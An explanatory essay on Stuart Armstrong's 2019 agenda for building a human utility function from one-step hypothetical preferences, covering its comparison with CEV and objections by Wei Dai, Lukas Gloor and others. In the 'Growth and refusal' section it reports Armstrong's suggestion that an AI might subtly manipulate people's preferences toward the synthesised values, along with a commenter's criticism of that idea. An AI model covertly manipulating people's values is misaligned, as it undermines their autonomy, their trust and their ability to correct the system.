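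That test works for rabbits because an observer can check whether a rabbit is present, but nobody knows what to check to find out whether an unfamiliar kind of machine is having a conscious experience. We learned the concept's usual associations, such as a face, speech and flinching from pain, from humans and animals, and they may conflict when applied to the machine. Moving the problem to symbol grounding therefore leaves Wei Dai's question open, and the AI needs an answer before it can apply his preference to all possible worlds.

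*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a friendly critique on LessWrong, extends this worry to values in general. Its author expected people who agree on every everyday case to reach very different conclusions about trolley problems or utopias. A commenter proposed that the AI should find all the reasonable ways to generalise someone's values, construct cases where those generalisations conflict, and ask the person about them. This would be an efficient way to choose one-step hypotheticals. The critic replied that people give unprincipled and contradictory answers to such questions because they have spent far too little time on them. The critic also distrusted people's meta-preferences, since following what people say about how to reason would often be disastrous.

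The same critic suspected that Armstrong had designed too much by hand, since large models with plenty of computing power had beaten hand-designed features in areas such as image recognition. Asked a similar question in the interview, Armstrong replied that engineers can compare an image classifier's output with the right answer, but they have no right answer to compare U_H with, so more data would not help them tell which of many possible results is wrong. He added constraints by hand to rule out the disastrous ones.

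### Would a rough version be safe?

An exact U_H would involve millions of judgements that nobody ever makes, so any real AI would have to approximate it, probably badly. Armstrong argued that even a poor approximation would avoid terrible outcomes. One such outcome would be an AI ending all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. We can easily see that most people's preferences would not endorse total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI can see it too and would not make that mistake.

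A commenter objected that the AI's intelligence cannot be a reason to trust the synthesis procedure if, as Armstrong seemed to want, the procedure is separate from the AI and produces a utility function for it to follow. Armstrong replied that the passage was only about the value of approximating the ideal. The commenter then restated the argument: if the ideal synthesis correctly defines what people want, a smart AI can approximate it without making errors that humans would recognise.

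This version is more plausible, but it covers only errors of approximation. If the definition itself is wrong, for example because it discounts the wrong answers, a smarter AI will follow the mistake more accurately. The commenter also asked how to make the AI aim at the ideal synthesis, and why anyone should trust the ideal. Armstrong answered the first question by saying that designers would give the AI grounded concepts, a definition and a list of valid ways to approximate it. He answered the second by pointing to the rest of the agenda, where he proposes testing the synthesis in toy environments and checking U_H against a few outside criteria. He said both questions needed more research.

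### Predicting answers that nobody gives

The AI also has to estimate how a particular person would answer questions it never asks them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can do this with ordinary survey questions. They gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared the participants' answers with the model's predictions on 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article.

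The predictions had an average accuracy of 0.748, where 1 means a perfect match and random answers score 0.629. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, so the hundreds of other answers made almost no difference on this measure. They helped somewhat in predicting who would answer higher or lower than others. The average correlation between predicted and real answers was low in both cases, at about 0.20 with the full record and 0.15 with demographics alone.

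Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed most of this data together with three other datasets. In all four, guessing the average human answer to each question beat the model's personalised predictions. One dataset included people who had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate stable differences between people from noise. About 61% of the variation around the average answer was stable, and most of that was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but coriander less. The model captured only about a tenth of this question-specific part, and fine-tuning on human answers made it worse.

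The model captured about a quarter of the question-specific differences in people's support for policies, but less than 1% on the questions outside that task. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the personal records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. Simple statistical models trained on other people's answers to the same question got more out of the records, which suggests that the language model failed to use at least some of the relevant information.

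Neither study tested Armstrong's agenda. The researchers predicted survey answers, not the mental models behind them, and did not combine the answers into a utility function. The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models may do better. But an AI with the same weakness would tend to replace a person's unusual reactions with typical ones, so the resulting U_H might look sensible but reflect an average person's preferences rather than H's.

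## Comparison with extrapolated volition and the objection that values would be frozen

Even if an AI could predict all of H's reactions correctly, U_H would describe H as H is today, whereas CEV would follow people who know far more and have had time to change. *One-step hypothetical preferences* calls the idea the first tentative step of CEV, and this is fairly literally true. Hearing a new question teaches a person one thing, which is a very small case of Yudkowsky's "if we knew more". CEV would then ask the person who had absorbed that question what they thought of the next one, and continue until they had received a long education. Armstrong's AI returns to the unchanged person after each question, so the drift from Armstrong 1 to Armstrong 7 does not begin.

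| | CEV | One-step hypotheticals |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement counts | Humanity's, where many people's extrapolated wishes agree | One person's, at or around a given time |
| How far the person changes | They know more, think faster and grow closer to their ideals and to each other | They hear one short question |
| False beliefs | The idealised person no longer holds them | The AI removes or qualifies preferences that rest on them |
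| Cruel or bigoted values | May disappear as the person learns and reflects | Stay, unless they rest on a false belief or the person's own meta-preferences oppose them |

The two proposals mostly agree about errors of fact. Suppose H wants to date someone because H expects the relationship to bring happiness and respect. Under the 2019 agenda, the AI would treat happiness and respect as H's preferences and steer H away from the relationship if it would bring neither. By the same reasoning, it would give Yudkowsky's Fred the box that contains the diamond.

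Armstrong's method and CEV treat cruel preferences differently. Armstrong accepted that a bigoted H will have a bigoted U_H. If H despises a group of people because he believes they are all thieves, the AI can correct the belief and reduce the preference to "if they were thieves, I would despise them". If H simply finds them repellent and is content to feel that way, the preference stays. Under CEV, he might lose it after long reflection, but only because CEV allows the kind of change that Armstrong feared. Armstrong suggested removing people's wishes to harm others before combining many people's utility functions, but he left that whole stage outside the agenda.

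### Which situations count

In March 2019, Armstrong gave a more general reason for leaving out the wiser self. A judgement counts as a basic preference only if the person makes it, or would make it, in a "reasonable" situation. In his example, Mrs X walks past a restaurant and wants sushi, and her judgement counts, as does the one Mr Y would have made if he had walked past too. The AI discards judgements that someone would make only after something like drugs or brain surgery, because people can come to endorse almost anything in the right situation.

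Armstrong also considered CEV's idealising conditions highly atypical, so what people would want under them has no direct bearing on their preferences. The rule restricts the situation someone judges from, but not what they can judge.

Someone in a reasonable situation can therefore wish their preferences were more like the ones CEV would produce, and Armstrong allowed this wish to count as a meta-preference. CEV can influence the result through such a wish, but it's less clear how much. A strict reading of the June agenda's rule for conditional preferences would exclude the wish, because no short stream of information could show someone what humanity would want after a very long education, while a looser reading would include it as one weighted preference among many.

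"Reasonable" is also a vague standard, since "if Mr Y had spent four years studying ethics" is a counterfactual too. Armstrong relied on the one-step limits to exclude such cases, and he did not want the AI to influence the definition.

### Are first answers better?

The limits also exclude taking time to think, which people normally respect. For this reason, the commenter tailcalled was suspicious of the violin buyer's first answers, whereas Armstrong had distrusted her later ones. By the next day, the buyer might have remembered that she has nowhere to keep a violin, but she might also have become attached to the first number she thought of.

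Tailcalled's point is most convincing when someone thinks alone, and Armstrong's when the AI asks the questions and could gain from steering the answers. The agenda treats this as a trade-off, since preferences averaged over a short period may reflect passing urges, while a longer period leaves more room for manipulation or drift. Armstrong also allowed the AI to use later preferences, such as the buyer's second thoughts, as evidence about earlier ones if it had a good theory of how preferences change.

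The AI could also collect many of those second thoughts as separate first reactions, by considering how she would respond if asked about storage or prices in other shops. It would then have to weigh them for her. This answers tailcalled only if the AI weighs them as she would after thinking it over, and her first reactions may not show how she would weigh them.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on an AI alignment wiki, argues for extrapolation by considering a much longer delay. It asks whether you would want to be stuck with an off-the-cuff definition a million years later.

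### Wei Dai's objection

The buyer can return the violin, but an AI that acts on U_H may be much harder to redirect. Armstrong chose a utility function partly because it tends to stay stable when an agent modifies itself. He expected human values to stabilise soon anyway, as people begin to modify themselves, and thought it safer to start with a decent synthesis than to let values drift until they happened to stabilise.

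Wei Dai objected that Armstrong was assuming an answer to the unsettled philosophical question of whether there are moral truths that don't depend on what people want, as moral realists believe. Constructing values from people's preferences makes sense if there are no such truths, but could miss them if there are. Dai's example was total hedonic utilitarianism, which values only the total balance of pleasure over pain. If this theory is true and Armstrong's scheme devotes only a small fraction of the universe's resources to it, Dai would consider the outcome terrible. He didn't claim that the theory is true. He was very uncertain, so he didn't want a plan that depended on any one view of what morality is.

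He also worried about relying on people's own meta-preferences. He would be less concerned about someone like the philosopher William MacAskill, but he thought many people had terrible meta-preferences. Different people's meta-preferences would also probably lead to different values, which cannot all be right if realism is true. Even MacAskill would be a difficult case because he works out his values by doing philosophy, so an AI that extracted his meta-preferences correctly would seemingly have to learn to do philosophy.

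Dai calls the study of how to do philosophy *metaphilosophy*. In 2019 he had a small hope that someone would solve it in time, with a solution that most philosophically sophisticated people would recognise as right. If nobody did, he thought the world would need to coordinate to stop competitive pressure from leading people to lock in their values before they can correct them. He argued that nobody would need a scheme like Armstrong's if there were no race to build powerful AI.

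Armstrong replied that he was aiming for an adequate result and doubted that an optimal one exists. If someone had a specific moral theory and compelling reasons to follow it, Armstrong would defer to it. Designers could add the theory to the synthesis directly, or tell people about it and let it enter through their preferences. If someone had terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. He expected MacAskill to find his own U_H understandable but a little ad hoc, and considered that good enough.

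Telling people about a new moral theory helps only while their opinions can still change the synthesis. Once an AI has begun to act on a fixed U_H, new evidence for the theory makes no difference unless U_H already includes a wish to follow such evidence. Armstrong thought such a wish was easy to include. One commenter would accept moral realism if centuries of discussion among philosophers, in a safe environment, led to a consensus for it, or if an AI that was demonstrably good at philosophy gave a convincing argument for it. Armstrong said that a conditional meta-preference could cover both cases. Moral truth would then have a large role but would not override everything else, because the commenter's present wish to follow it was not that much stronger than their other preferences.

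How much this matters depends on the theory. Suppose total hedonic utilitarianism is true and gets 30% of the available resources. If happiness increases in proportion to resources, and the other 70% produces none, the universe will contain only 30% of the happiness it could have had. Armstrong pointed out that most people's values don't scale in proportion to quantity. Even those who say they believe in total utilitarianism tend to care less about each addition as the numbers grow, so they might consider the outcome very good. But this defines "adequate" by people's present preferences, and Dai was questioning whether those preferences should be the standard.

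Dai's alternative, teaching AIs metaphilosophy, has a similar problem. In *All of Lukas_Gloor's Comments + Replies*, Lukas Gloor agreed that it seemed more robust, but wondered how anyone would know they had found the right way to do it. He argued that at some point people have to hand control to a framework or reflection procedure specified in advance, and he didn't see why Armstrong's approach wasn't already close to that point. He was much less sure about Armstrong's method for combining preferences into a utility function. If Gloor is right, every proposal fixes something in advance, and the disagreement is about how much to fix and how soon.

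### The dispute in 2025

Dai and Gloor took up the question again in 2025, in the comments on the LessWrong post *Reminder morality is unsolved*. Dai argued that competition for status can exaggerate an accidental feature of a culture's morality until it becomes absurd, while the people involved see the change as moral progress. His example was filial piety in China, which became so extreme that people praised someone as a moral exemplar for cutting off a piece of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent. He argued that giving godlike powers to unreflective people whose values drift like this could be as catastrophic as a takeover by unaligned AI.

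One-step hypotheticals offer little protection against this kind of drift. They limit how far the AI can change someone's values while learning them, but the person's culture has already had decades to change them. The devoted child might immediately say yes if asked whether the sacrifice was right. The synthesis would have to find opposing preferences elsewhere, such as a wish not to see anyone maimed. The example is also awkward for CEV, because people who "grow up farther together" have more time to compete for status.

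Gloor is not a moral realist in the usual sense, but he shared Dai's concern that people given powerful AIs would do a poor job of reflecting on their values. He still thought that reasoning about values never finishes unless people settle some assumptions about how to reason, and that staying uncertain has drawbacks. He doubted, for example, that he would have found as many important considerations if he had been less sure of his values. Dai asked why anyone should settle these assumptions now, when future tools might show what conclusions each set would lead to after a hundred years of thought. He also asked whether Gloor would have given the same advice to people a thousand years ago. Gloor answered that even a far more intelligent Dai might find the number of considerations disorienting.

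Elsewhere, Dai has said that the problem seems to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy "so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it". Few answers in philosophy have met that standard. Without such a breakthrough, the world would have to keep coordinating indefinitely, and the first group to stop could lock in its own values.

### Growth and refusal

Armstrong partly conceded that his agenda would freeze people's values. Many people see moral growth as part of who they are, and he had no satisfactory way to preserve it once values stabilise. Some apparent moral changes would still be possible, because they come from learning facts. For example, someone who wants to be an anarchist only if anarchism makes people flourish most could become one, or stop being one, without changing their deeper values.

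Further change is more difficult. Armstrong considered making people's values gradually less selfish, but this felt like a cheat to him because everyone would already know where they would end up. He also considered letting values change freely within certain bounds. Because changing values makes long-term plans less efficient, he thought people would need strong positive pressure to use that freedom. He left the details for later work.

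People might also reject U_H simply because a machine had assigned it to them. One commenter on *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* thought that people commonly have a strong wish to follow their "illegible whims", which is hard to reconcile with any fixed utility function. Armstrong expected people's other preferences to prevent the AI from forcibly rewriting them to accept U_H. He suggested involving people in constructing U_H so that they would be more willing to accept it. He also suggested that designers who were confident that U_H was fairly safe might want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it.

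A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let people change U_H when they objected, and warned that people would trust the AI less if they discovered it was manipulating them. The manipulation is a serious problem for the proposal because Armstrong kept the questions short so that the AI would not shape the values it was learning, yet manipulating people afterwards would let it shape those values to match its own estimate.

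### From one step to concept extrapolation

By 2022, Armstrong was working at the company Aligned AI on how to extend a concept to situations nobody had in mind when forming it. In *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, he used *model splintering* to mean the breakdown of the concepts a goal depends on, and *concept extrapolation* to mean extending those concepts to the new situation. The agenda had largely left this problem to machine learning and symbol grounding, a choice Dai had criticised.

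In Armstrong's toy example, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Either the face or the word could explain the labels. The AI then meets pictures of unsmiling people with the word "happy" on them. It should notice that the two features no longer match, and generate both as candidates for what its reward was about. Armstrong thought that generating a good candidate was most of the problem, and that asking a human to choose between the candidates was a stopgap for current systems.

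The newer approach still starts from something like one-step hypotheticals, which Armstrong described as every person's judgements about every realistic, short environment that wouldn't "break their brain". The AI then extends these judgements to extreme new environments, so the result can go far beyond anyone's first reaction. In an online comment, Armstrong said this had changed the aim of AI safety from matching idealised human values to having an AI "construct values that are reasonable extensions of human values".

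One of Armstrong's favourite examples is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he considers a successful extrapolation. If someone had asked the signers of the Declaration of Independence in 1776 whether women should vote, most would presumably have said no immediately. Their one-step answers would have counted against extending the vote to women, unless the synthesis gave their general principle more weight than their reaction to the specific question.

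Values that develop with the AI's understanding of the world are less frozen than a single U_H. But someone still has to choose the rule for how they develop, as Gloor had argued. Armstrong listed several options, such as favouring simplicity, idealising human feedback, or starting from basic preferences or meta-preferences, and said he didn't know which would work best.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, said that a person's wish for a high bank balance might continue forever, or might reverse once the Bitcoin blockchain reached a certain length. Both possibilities fit everything the person has wanted so far, and a cautious compromise between them would give the AI nothing to aim for. Armstrong replied that the AI should ignore reversals that happen for no apparent reason, as scientists do. He added that people's meta-preferences would also count against such reversals, and cited his 2019 agenda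 to explain how the AI would use them.

He reported modest results in the interview. His mathematical theory was so general that he could easily construct cases where extrapolation succeeded and cases where it failed, and he wasn't sure the theory was useful except as a thinking tool. His team could separate the features in simple images with fairly standard training methods, and hoped to do the same for game-playing agents. They were considering a test on CoinRun, a platform game in which agents trained to reach a coin at the far right had learned only to go right, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else.
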